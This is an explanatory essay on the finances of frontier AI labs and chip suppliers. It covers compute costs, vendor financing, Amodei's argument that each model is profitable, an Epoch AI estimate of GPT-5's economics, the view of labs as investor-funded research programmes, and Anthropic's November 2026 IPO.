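# Research programme or profitable product: how frontier AI labs and chip suppliers pay for AI progress

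## How money moves between customers, AI labs, cloud companies and chip makers

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They sell the use of their models and spend heavily on compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run them, which they buy as chips or rent by the hour. Much of that compute goes into developing future models, which earn nothing yet. Customers cover part of the bill, in a share that varies from lab to lab, and investors, cloud companies and chip makers help cover the rest. This raises the questions of what pays for AI progress and whether progress would continue if that money slowed.

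OpenAI's compute, which it measures by the electricity the machines draw, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### From the customer to the chip factory

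A business that pays Anthropic for help with writing software probably pays by use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put usage fees from businesses at about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic's largest expense is compute. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion, according to Forlini's report on the company's share prospectus, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Compute therefore took 48 cents of each dollar from customers. In the third quarter it took about 58 cents, based on a ratio from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Both figures include compute for research as well as for answering customers.

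Most of those cents go to cloud companies, which own the data centres. The largest, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Smaller "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave specialise in renting out AI chips. A cloud company has to buy its machines before it can rent them out, so the lab's payment this month goes toward hardware bought earlier.

Chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Figures from Young Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, imply a lower share. In Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, he put the cost of a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest systems at up to $47 billion, with up to 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each. The racks would account for 69% of the total. The site would use $1.3 billion of electricity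 a year, while depreciation, the share of the hardware's cost counted each year as it ages, would be six times that.

Most of the hardware money goes to chip designers, above all Nvidia, which sells the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI models run on. AMD also sells GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 67 cents on each dollar of sales.

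Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic, which does the calculating. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and TSMC then joins logic and memory in one package. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one recent chip: about $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, and less than 15% of the total for the logic. Epoch AI infers a chip-level margin of about 80%, which implies a price near $32,000. It cautions that Nvidia's actual margin on these chips is probably lower because Nvidia sells most of them inside larger systems.

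Bernstein's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* estimates that chip foundries and memory makers each receive 3–4% of the cost of building a data centre. If a cloud company spent all of Anthropic's second-quarter rent on building new data centres, only three or four cents of each dollar Anthropic's customers paid would reach the firms that manufacture the chips. This is a rough calculation, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

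A supplier that receives only a small share of the money can still delay everyone else. Memory makers have effectively sold all they can produce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the shortage will last through 2027. As a result, more customer spending does not immediately produce more chips.

### Investment and credit in the other direction

Money from sales flows from customers towards manufacturers, but much investment and credit flows the other way, from sellers to the companies that buy from them. A seller that helps its customer buy, through loans, investment, leases or guarantees, is providing vendor financing. People call it circular financing when the seller also owns part of the customer, because the money can return to the seller as sales.

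Chip companies provide some of the financing for AI infrastructure. Forlini lists $42 billion in potential financing from the chip designer Broadcom for Anthropic's infrastructure. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion, but that figure combines support for buyers with orders placed with factories.

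Cloud companies invest in labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested significant sums in Anthropic, and they also rent it compute, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Microsoft has closer ties to OpenAI. It owned roughly 27% of the company after a restructuring in 2025, by OpenAI's account. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts.

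The cloud companies have paid for data centres mostly out of the profits of older businesses. But in June 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If it does, they will have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference.

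In manufacturing, the financing runs the other way, with buyers supporting their suppliers. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. In November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the base layers that chips sit on, will expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold, with production due to begin in the second half of 2027. Factories take years to build, so someone has to promise to buy their output before anyone knows what AI customers will want when they open.

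### Three uses of the same chips

A lab uses its chips for training, experiments and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model. Experiments are everything the lab tries while developing it, including small trial runs, tests of new methods, generating artificial training data, and models it never releases. Inference is running a finished model to answer users.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research compute went to training the models they released. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6% and 12.3%. The estimates are rough because they rest on guesses about chip prices and how heavily the chips were used, but in all three cases experiments and other research took most of the money. A later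 lab that already knows which ideas work could in principle skip much of this research spending.

The timing of these costs also differs. Inference costs rise with use, so they arrive with the customer's payment. A lab pays for training and experiments before it has a model to sell. For this reason, Denain and Wu matched each period's research spending to the models released a quarter later. If the new model sells badly, the lab cannot get the money back. These upfront costs are large. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, with a higher share for research the year before.

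### One small lab's accounts

People who disagree about whether AI labs make money are often looking at different lines of the accounts. Suppose customers pay a small lab, Larch, $100 million in a year. Larch spends $40 million on inference, $70 million on training and experiments, $30 million on staff (including $10 million paid in its own shares) and $10 million on sales and offices.

| Term | What it measures | Larch |
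|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales over the year | $100 million |
| Annualized revenue | A recent month scaled up to a year; Larch sold $15 million in December | $180 million |
| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers | 60% |
| Operating profit or loss | Revenue minus all running costs, research included | $50 million loss |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | The same, without items the company chooses to remove, here the pay in shares | $40 million loss |
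| Net loss | The operating loss plus $5 million of interest and a $45 million accounting charge on convertible notes | $100 million |
| Capital spending | Purchases of long-lived equipment; Larch buys servers on 31 December | $20 million |
| Compute commitments | Contracts for future compute, here over the next three years | $300 million |

Larch has $180 million in annualized revenue and keeps 60 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving its customers, but it also lost as much as it sold. Its supporters can accurately cite the revenue and margin, and its critics the loss.

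The accounting charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of what it owes the noteholders, and the company records the increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Tully reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from such notes, alongside an *adjusted* operating profit of $1.62 billion.

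Larch spent $65 million more in cash than its business brought in. The table leaves out this figure, which is the most useful one for working out who pays. Operations used $40 million more cash than they brought in (the shares Larch gave its staff cost no cash), interest took $5 million and the servers took $20 million. The $65 million had to come from outsiders or from money Larch had saved from an earlier funding round. The servers will enter the running costs only gradually, at $4 million a year if Larch expects them to last five years.

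The commitments do not affect this year's profit, but they may matter most. Larch has promised about $100 million a year, equal to its entire current revenue. Tully puts the share of Anthropic's large infrastructure contracts that cannot be cancelled at 70%. If the same share applies to Larch, it owes $210 million even if every customer leaves.

Labs have some choice in how they report revenue. Suppose a cloud company sold some of Larch's services and kept $5 million as its cut. Larch can count those sales in full, reporting total revenue of $100 million and recording the cut as a selling cost, or it can leave the cut out and report $95 million. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says Anthropic uses the first method. The operating loss is the same with both methods, but comparing labs' revenue can be misleading if they use different ones.

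### Labs with and without other profits

Larch resembles OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use and have no older business to fund them, so they need outside money when sales fall short of spending. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own their data centres and make large profits from other businesses, mainly advertising. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together hold about a third of the world's AI compute and guesses that their labs use around half of it. The rest serves cloud customers and runs tasks such as choosing what appears in people's feeds. Together with OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, these labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a funding squeeze at the labs would not by itself remove all demand for chips.

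The AI lab SpaceXAI is harder to classify because its owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, has begun to rent some of the capacity in its data centres to competing labs. Anthropic alone has agreed to deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

MiniMax and Z.ai are the Chinese labs closest to the OpenAI pattern. Both rent most of their research compute, and both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. But over twelve months MiniMax spent only $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million, about 3% and 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

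OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of at least $1 billion from Musk, Peter Thiel and others (Fortune, 2019). *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quotes its aim of developing AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". To raise more money, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Greg Brockman, then the chairman, told Data Center Dynamics that the investment was cash rather than cloud credits and that OpenAI would spend it within five years, "and maybe much faster". At its 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in about a week. The for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

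### Three views of the arrangement

One view is that the labs are sound businesses that spend ahead of growth. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, points to Anthropic's gross margin on inference, which it says rose from 38% to over 70% within months in 2026. A second view is that the labs are research programmes, which investors fund in the hope of something much bigger than today's products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers AI that improves AI to be the company's core business plan. A third view is that chip suppliers are financing demand for their own chips, and would lose some of those sales if the financing stopped.

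These views can all be partly true, and of different labs at different times. They differ on whether sales cover research as well as inference, whether revenue can grow fast enough to meet the commitments, how much of the demand for chips is funded by the sellers themselves, and how long chips keep their value as collateral for loans. They also differ on how much AI progress depends on buying more chips. If better methods can produce much of that progress, a fall in chip purchases could ruin some investors without stopping most of the progress.

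## The view that labs are profitable businesses spending ahead of growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lab can make money on every model it releases and still report a bigger loss each year. He made the argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. By the time a model brings in money, the lab is paying for a successor that costs several times more, so its annual accounts combine the sales of the smaller model with the cost of the larger one. Amodei would treat each model as a separate company with its own costs and sales.

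Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more modest claim to reporters the same month. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him as saying "We're profitable on inference" and "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." That would mean OpenAI's sales covered the cost of answering users, but not necessarily of building the models. Altman expects sales to cover both in time. Search Engine Journal reports that in December 2025 he told an interviewer that as revenue grows and inference takes up more of OpenAI's computers, it "eventually subsumes the training expense".

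### Amodei's example, year by year

In Amodei's example, which he called cartoonish, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. Each new model costs ten times as much as the last and again brings in twice its cost a year later. He left out inference costs, so the sales below are best read as revenue after those costs.

| Year | Sales of last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result | Running total |
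|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion loss | –$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion loss | –$0.9 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss | –$8.9 billion |
| 2026, if training costs stop growing | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion profit | +$1.1 billion |
| 2027, the same | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion profit | +$11.1 billion |

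Amodei's figures stop in 2025. The last two rows extend them by assuming that the lab keeps spending $10 billion a year on training and that each model still brings in twice its cost. The lab then recovers all its earlier losses in the first year that training spending stops growing. He expects something like this to happen once models are as large as anyone can afford to make them.

He also described a worse outcome, in which models stop getting better. The lab would then have spent $10 billion on a model worth no more to customers than the last one, and the business would shrink back to its earlier size. If it returned to training $1 billion models that bring in $2 billion, it would make $1 billion a year and need about nine years to recover its losses. When costs rise tenfold with each model, the newest one accounts for about 90% of all the lab's training spending. So even if every past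 model made money, the lab would still have to recover most of that spending from a model it has yet to sell.

The company can make a profit while its training costs are still growing. In the example, each model brings in twice what it cost, so the company breaks even if the next model costs twice as much as the last and makes a profit if it costs less. Amodei gave more generous numbers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the lab spends $10 billion on the next model in the same year, so it loses $7 billion that year. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. With these numbers, the company breaks even when training costs triple from one model to the next.

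Actual spending growth is closer to that rate than to tenfold. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those figures include inference, so they are only a rough guide to training costs.

The example also assumes that customers will pay ten times more for a model that cost the lab ten times more. Amodei expects this because a better model can do more valuable work. If a lab spends ten times as much and the model improves from the level of a good undergraduate to that of a good PhD student, he said, a pharmaceutical company will often say that it is worth about ten times more. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing at the start of 2023 to around $100 million that year and $1 billion in 2024.

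In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a blog post on the argument, Dubach doubts that customers will keep valuing improvements this highly as the cost of a model rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. Amodei also acknowledged to Collison that growth might slow once revenue reached a certain size, though he did not know whether it would.

### What a model has to earn

A model pays for itself if:

> lifetime revenue – inference cost > training cost + the model's share of other research

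The left side is the model's monthly revenue times its gross margin times the number of months it is on sale. A model that cost $5 billion to develop, including research, and brings in $1.5 billion a month would recover that cost in ten months at a gross margin of 33%, five and a half months at 60%, and just over four months at 80%.

Collison suggested to Amodei that models were earning back their costs in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to "make any specific claims" but said that the business, model by model, "looks very viable". Ten months would be an excellent payback period for a machine that lasts five years, but it means a loss on a model that a rival may overtake in three or four months.

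The formula omits the growth of training costs because that growth does not affect whether a model already on sale pays for itself. It determines how much the company loses in the meantime and how much more the next model will have to earn.

### GPT-5 as a test

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. OpenAI does not publish sales for individual models, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months, including access to older models. They based their estimates largely on press reports about OpenAI's finances. The figures here are from March 2026, when they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs.

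| Item | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | Monthly sales rose from about $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December |
| Inference | $4 billion | OpenAI's inference costs for 2025, in proportion to revenue; includes free users |
| Staff | $1 billion | The 40% of staff costs that the study assigns to running models |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
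| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion | Spending in 2024, scaled up by 1.6 to 2 times |
| Research and development | $5 billion | All such spending between the release of o3, an earlier model, in April and GPT-5's launch |

Subtracting inference costs from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30% (the study's range is 25% to 45%). Staff, marketing and offices used up almost all of that profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft around 20% of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues excluded this payment because it divides the proceeds between two companies and has little to do with what a model costs.

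GPT-5 therefore earned back about 40% of its development cost, even when measured by gross profit, the more favourable measure. At $500 million a month, it would have needed ten months to earn back the full cost, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

The three researchers acknowledge that the $5 billion depends on several arbitrary choices. Starting the count in April leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that helped make GPT-5 possible, but the total includes some spending between April and August on research that will help later models. The figure may also be slightly high. The study estimates OpenAI's research and development spending at $15 billion for 2025 and assumes it was growing 2.3-fold a year, which implies about $4.3 billion for those months. GPT-5 falls well short of either figure.

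OpenAI's results look better over a longer period. Sevilla and colleagues also tried counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same product. By early March 2026, the combined gross profit was around $4 billion, against development costs of more than $7 billion, and they thought three more months of sales might close the gap. The result therefore depends partly on which releases are counted as one model.

The case study is a problem for Amodei's explanation of the losses as well as his claim about profits. In his example, growth in training costs accounts for the whole loss. But when spending grows 2.3-fold a year, spending in one four-month period is only about a quarter less than in the next. OpenAI's gross profit would have covered the $5 billion it had already spent only if that bill had been 60% smaller. Growth explains some of OpenAI's loss in late 2025, but most of it came from a low margin and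 a short time on sale.

Free users caused much of the low margin, taking up 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Without them, the margin for the year would have been about 66% instead of 33%. OpenAI cannot simply drop them, since many paying customers presumably start out as free users, but a lab that sells mainly to businesses spends less on free users. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80% by September 2026, although that figure excludes payments to the partners that sell its models. With a margin of 80%, GPT-5 would have come within a few hundred million dollars of paying for itself in its four months.

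### Can a lab stop paying for research?

Patel accepted that each model might be profitable if treated as a company, but objected that a lab has to train the next one anyway. If it stopped, he told Amodei, "you'd make profit for two months", and then the margins would vanish because someone else would have the best model. Altman had conceded much the same to the reporters in August: "We will be always training the next thing." Amodei himself spoke in the Patel interview of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as going further in its prospectus and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to speed up its own research.

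This objection seems to me decisive against one version of the argument.

 Altman's "if we didn't pay for training" describes a company that would keep its customers for only a few months.

In Amodei's version, a lab can become profitable while continuing its research. In the last two rows of the table, the lab still spends $10 billion a year on training, and it makes a profit because that spending has stopped growing. Amodei gave Patel two reasons to expect spending to level off. The first is diminishing returns. A lab that raised research from 50% to 70% of its compute would have 1.4 times as much for training, but its model would be only a little better, and the lab might gain more by serving customers or hiring engineers. The second is that compute cannot keep outgrowing the economy that pays for it. The compute the industry builds has been tripling each year, while Amodei thinks the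 economy may grow by 10–20% a year even with powerful AI.

He then described a lab for which research is a permanent cost. It buys $100 billion of compute a year and uses half for training and half for inference. The inference brings in $150 billion of sales, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Each dollar spent on inference brings in three dollars, enough to pay for itself and for up to two dollars of research. Ignoring staff and other costs, any lab makes a profit when its gross margin is higher than the share of its compute that goes to research.

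OpenAI did not meet this condition in 2025. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures, it earned about $1.50 for each dollar it spent on inference. That left 50 cents for research, but OpenAI spent about 94 cents on research compute alone. Anthropic's position improved quickly in 2026. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), the company reported its first operating profit in the second quarter.

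Amodei does not regard a profit as proof that a lab has matured, because a lab may also make one by buying too little compute. It has to order compute a year or two ahead, before it knows how much customers will want. If demand is lower than it expected, the lab makes a loss but has plenty of compute for research. If demand is higher, inference takes compute away from research, so the lab makes a profit but its next model may be worse.

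The weakest assumption is that spending will level off while the labs are still competing. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year was worth much more than $300 billion, Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei replied that a lab that buys that much and misjudges demand by a year goes bankrupt. He expects three or four firms to survive, as in cloud computing, where the cost of entry keeps newcomers out and prices stay above costs. That is plausible for labs that depend on their own revenue, but a lab with a rich parent company or patient investors can keep raising its research budget for longer, and the others then have to follow or lose customers. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's spending had levelled off by November 2026.

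### Failed runs and salaries

Amodei's examples give the cost of "training" a model without saying what it includes. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to other work, including experiments, where chips spend more of their time idle because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If a model brought in twice the cost of its final run, it would cover only about a fifth of the cost of all that research compute.

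Counting only final training runs can make new models seem to be getting cheaper even when a lab is spending more on research. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run took less compute than that of the model before it, GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Failed experiments teach a lab what to avoid in later models, so a defender can reasonably object to charging them all to one model. Over several years, though, the lab's models together have to pay for all its research, because nothing else it sells will. They have to pay for salaries too. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that research staff cost OpenAI about $4.6 billion in 2025. Much of that was paid in shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

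### Copying

Competitors can also shorten a model's life by copying it. Dubach argues that if a lab spends $10 billion on a model and a free alternative is about as good six months later, the lab may never earn the $20 billion. In the formula, copying reduces both the months on sale and the margin, since customers with a cheap alternative will not pay much more for the original. Dubach concludes that labs have to keep releasing costlier models just to hold their position.

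Amodei's answer, which he gave to Collison, is that simple ideas spread quickly, but the skill of building complicated systems belongs to whole teams and is harder to leak. He also thinks that models differ from one another more than cloud services do, and cloud companies make good profits. Patel was not convinced, and pointed out that few technologies spread as fast as advances in AI methods.

Amodei made one exception, for AI models that learn to produce new AI models themselves. He said that ability could spread through the whole economy, and there might be "no moat around anything at all". He thinks this would come some way after very powerful AI. But if Mowshowitz is right that AI-led research is Anthropic's core business plan, the company is working towards an ability that could one day let others do without Anthropic.

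## The view that labs are research programmes paid for by investors

On the second view, a lab sells products to help pay for its research. Investors pay for the rest in return for a claim on whatever the research may one day produce, such as an AI that can do most of its own development. Years of losses are then normal, as they are at a young drug company, and current sales are a poor guide to what the lab is worth.

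OpenAI once described itself to investors in similar terms. In the operating agreement of its for-profit arm, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might never make a profit. It added that nobody could be sure what role money would play after artificial general intelligence, its term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return.

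The warning was partly a legal precaution, and Microsoft gained a major cloud customer, so its investment was hardly a donation. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, a limit that matters only to people who think a larger return is possible. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares.

### AI research by AI as a business plan

Mowshowitz calls "closing the loop" the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026. According to saanyaojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience*, the phrase is Anthropic's own and refers to AI systems that design, train, test and improve their successors. Researchers also call this recursive self-improvement.

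The passages that other readers quote from the filing describe Anthropic already using its models in its own research and development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a warning that a flaw in one version of Claude could pass into the next and compound. Anthropic also warns that it may not notice "a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after it has occurred".

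These are warnings about risk, not a business plan. But Carpenter, who is much more hostile to the company than Mowshowitz, also thought that Anthropic presents self-improvement as essential to keeping up with competitors. The phrase "core business plan" still overstates the quoted passages, because Anthropic could need automated research to stay ahead while expecting to earn its money by selling coding tools.

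In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at over 60% that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The company was more cautious in *When AI builds itself*, writing "We are not there yet" and calling recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable.

Part of the evidence is that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That is a big change in how the company works, but code is only part of research. Even when a model writes all the code for an experiment, the experiment's value may still come from the person who thought of it.

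### A breakthrough as an option

A financial option gives its owner the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. The owner can lose only what the option cost, and gains more the further the market price rises. Funding research in stages is similar, because each round buys investors the right to see some results before they decide whether to fund the next.

Suppose a lab called Rowan has no sales and needs $10 billion. It would spend $2 billion on a first stage with a 20% chance of promising results. The second stage would cost $8 billion and makes sense only if the first goes well. Rowan is worth $400 billion if both stages work and nothing otherwise.

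| Chance that the second stage works | Overall chance of success | Expected gain if investors must pay for both stages | Expected gain if they can stop after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | $10 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 10% | 2% | –$2 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 4% | 0.8% | –$6.8 billion | –$0.4 billion |

In the first row, a 5% chance of $400 billion is worth $20 billion on average. Investors who must pay for both stages subtract $10 billion from that. Those who can stop after the first stage always pay the first $2 billion but pay the other $8 billion only one time in five, so their average cost is $3.6 billion. It can therefore make sense to fund a lab through years of losses even if it has a 95% chance of failing.

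The value also depends heavily on investors' estimates. If they lower the second stage's chance of success from 25% to 10%, Rowan, which has no sales, loses almost three-quarters of its value. A disappointing result at a competitor could cause this, even if Rowan's researchers had done nothing wrong. The example also ignores how long investors must wait for a payoff. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would value a payoff five years away at only about half its size.

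Real labs are less free to stop than Rowan is. A non-cancellable compute contract commits a lab to paying for the second stage before it has seen the results of the first. The lab's shareholders can still walk away, since they can lose no more than they invested, but the cloud companies and lenders would then bear the loss.

People who don't invest in the labs could lose too. Anthropic's filing includes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan notes that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake, so they may favour gambles whose worst outcomes would fall on everyone else, which is one reason it matters who controls a lab.

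Some investors seem to have lowered their valuation of Anthropic after one quarter of slower sales growth, which should hardly have mattered to them if they were paying only for a breakthrough. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that some investors were by then discussing a value of $1.5–1.7 trillion, down from earlier talk of $2 trillion. But investors who cared only about research might have lowered their valuation too, because sales are also quick evidence of how the research is going. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors'.

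### What protects the result

Drug companies also ask investors to pay for years of research before they have anything to sell. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so revenue from the successes has to cover the cost of the failures. Investors accept those odds largely because of patents, which last 20 years from the application. Trials use up much of that time, but until the patent runs out nobody else may sell the drug, even if they know how to make it.

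AI labs have no protection as strong as a drug company's patents. A lab can patent a particular method, but it then has to publish it, and a competitor that achieves the same ability with a different method owes the lab nothing. Labs therefore depend mostly on secrecy and on being first. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. This is partly because Anthropic replaces its own models, but it suggests that a lab may have months to profit from a result, while a drug company has years.

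Automated research could make a lead last longer if the first lab to achieve it speeds up and pulls further ahead each month. But it is also the only ability for which Amodei thinks there may be no lasting protection. An investor paying mainly for that ability therefore has reason to worry about who would get the profits, even if the research succeeds.

Governments might also want some control over labs, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. In Rowan's case, if a government took over the lab whenever it succeeded, investors would lose the entire $400 billion payoff and still bear the losses from every failure.

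Labs are a better investment than drug companies in one respect, because they can sell the models they make along the way, while a half-tested drug earns nothing. Those sales reduce the amount investors have to put in and show whether customers value the progress so far.

### Who has paid so far

Some of Anthropic's first investors did resemble donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long donated money for work on AI risk, led its $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, who also funded such work, led a $580 million round in 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed.

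Cloud companies then provided much larger sums. Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Google committed about $3 billion by early 2025. Later funding rounds were even larger.

| Date | Lab | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
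| March 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | $110.8 billion in all | $380 billion in February, $965 billion in late May |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, on Nasdaq | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's funding round in late May put its valuation above OpenAI's latest, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) noted. Fourteen months earlier, Anthropic had been worth about a fifth as much as OpenAI.

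Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money" because it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Parekh's figures from the filing are nearly the same, with $141.1 billion raised and $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The conclusion needs some care, because Anthropic received most of the money in the first half of 2026 and had little time to spend it. At the end of 2025 it had raised about $30 billion, and a rough calculation from its cash flows suggests it had used some $13 billion of that, or more than 40%.

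Anthropic also reports an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, which is close to the amount it has raised but does not mean it has spent that money. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) attributes about 85% of the deficit to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash.

Investors have funded less than $10 billion, net, of Anthropic's work so far and have provided more than $130 billion for its future work. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. OpenAI fits the research view better, since its gross profit in late 2025 was less than the cost of developing GPT-5.

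### The Nasdaq listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had enlarged the offering. Some of the $81.3 billion may have gone to existing shareholders instead of Anthropic, because the prospectus also allowed them to sell their shares.

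Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the end of the day the price had fallen to just over $97, which was 17% above the offer price and implies a value of about $1.7 trillion. US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share.

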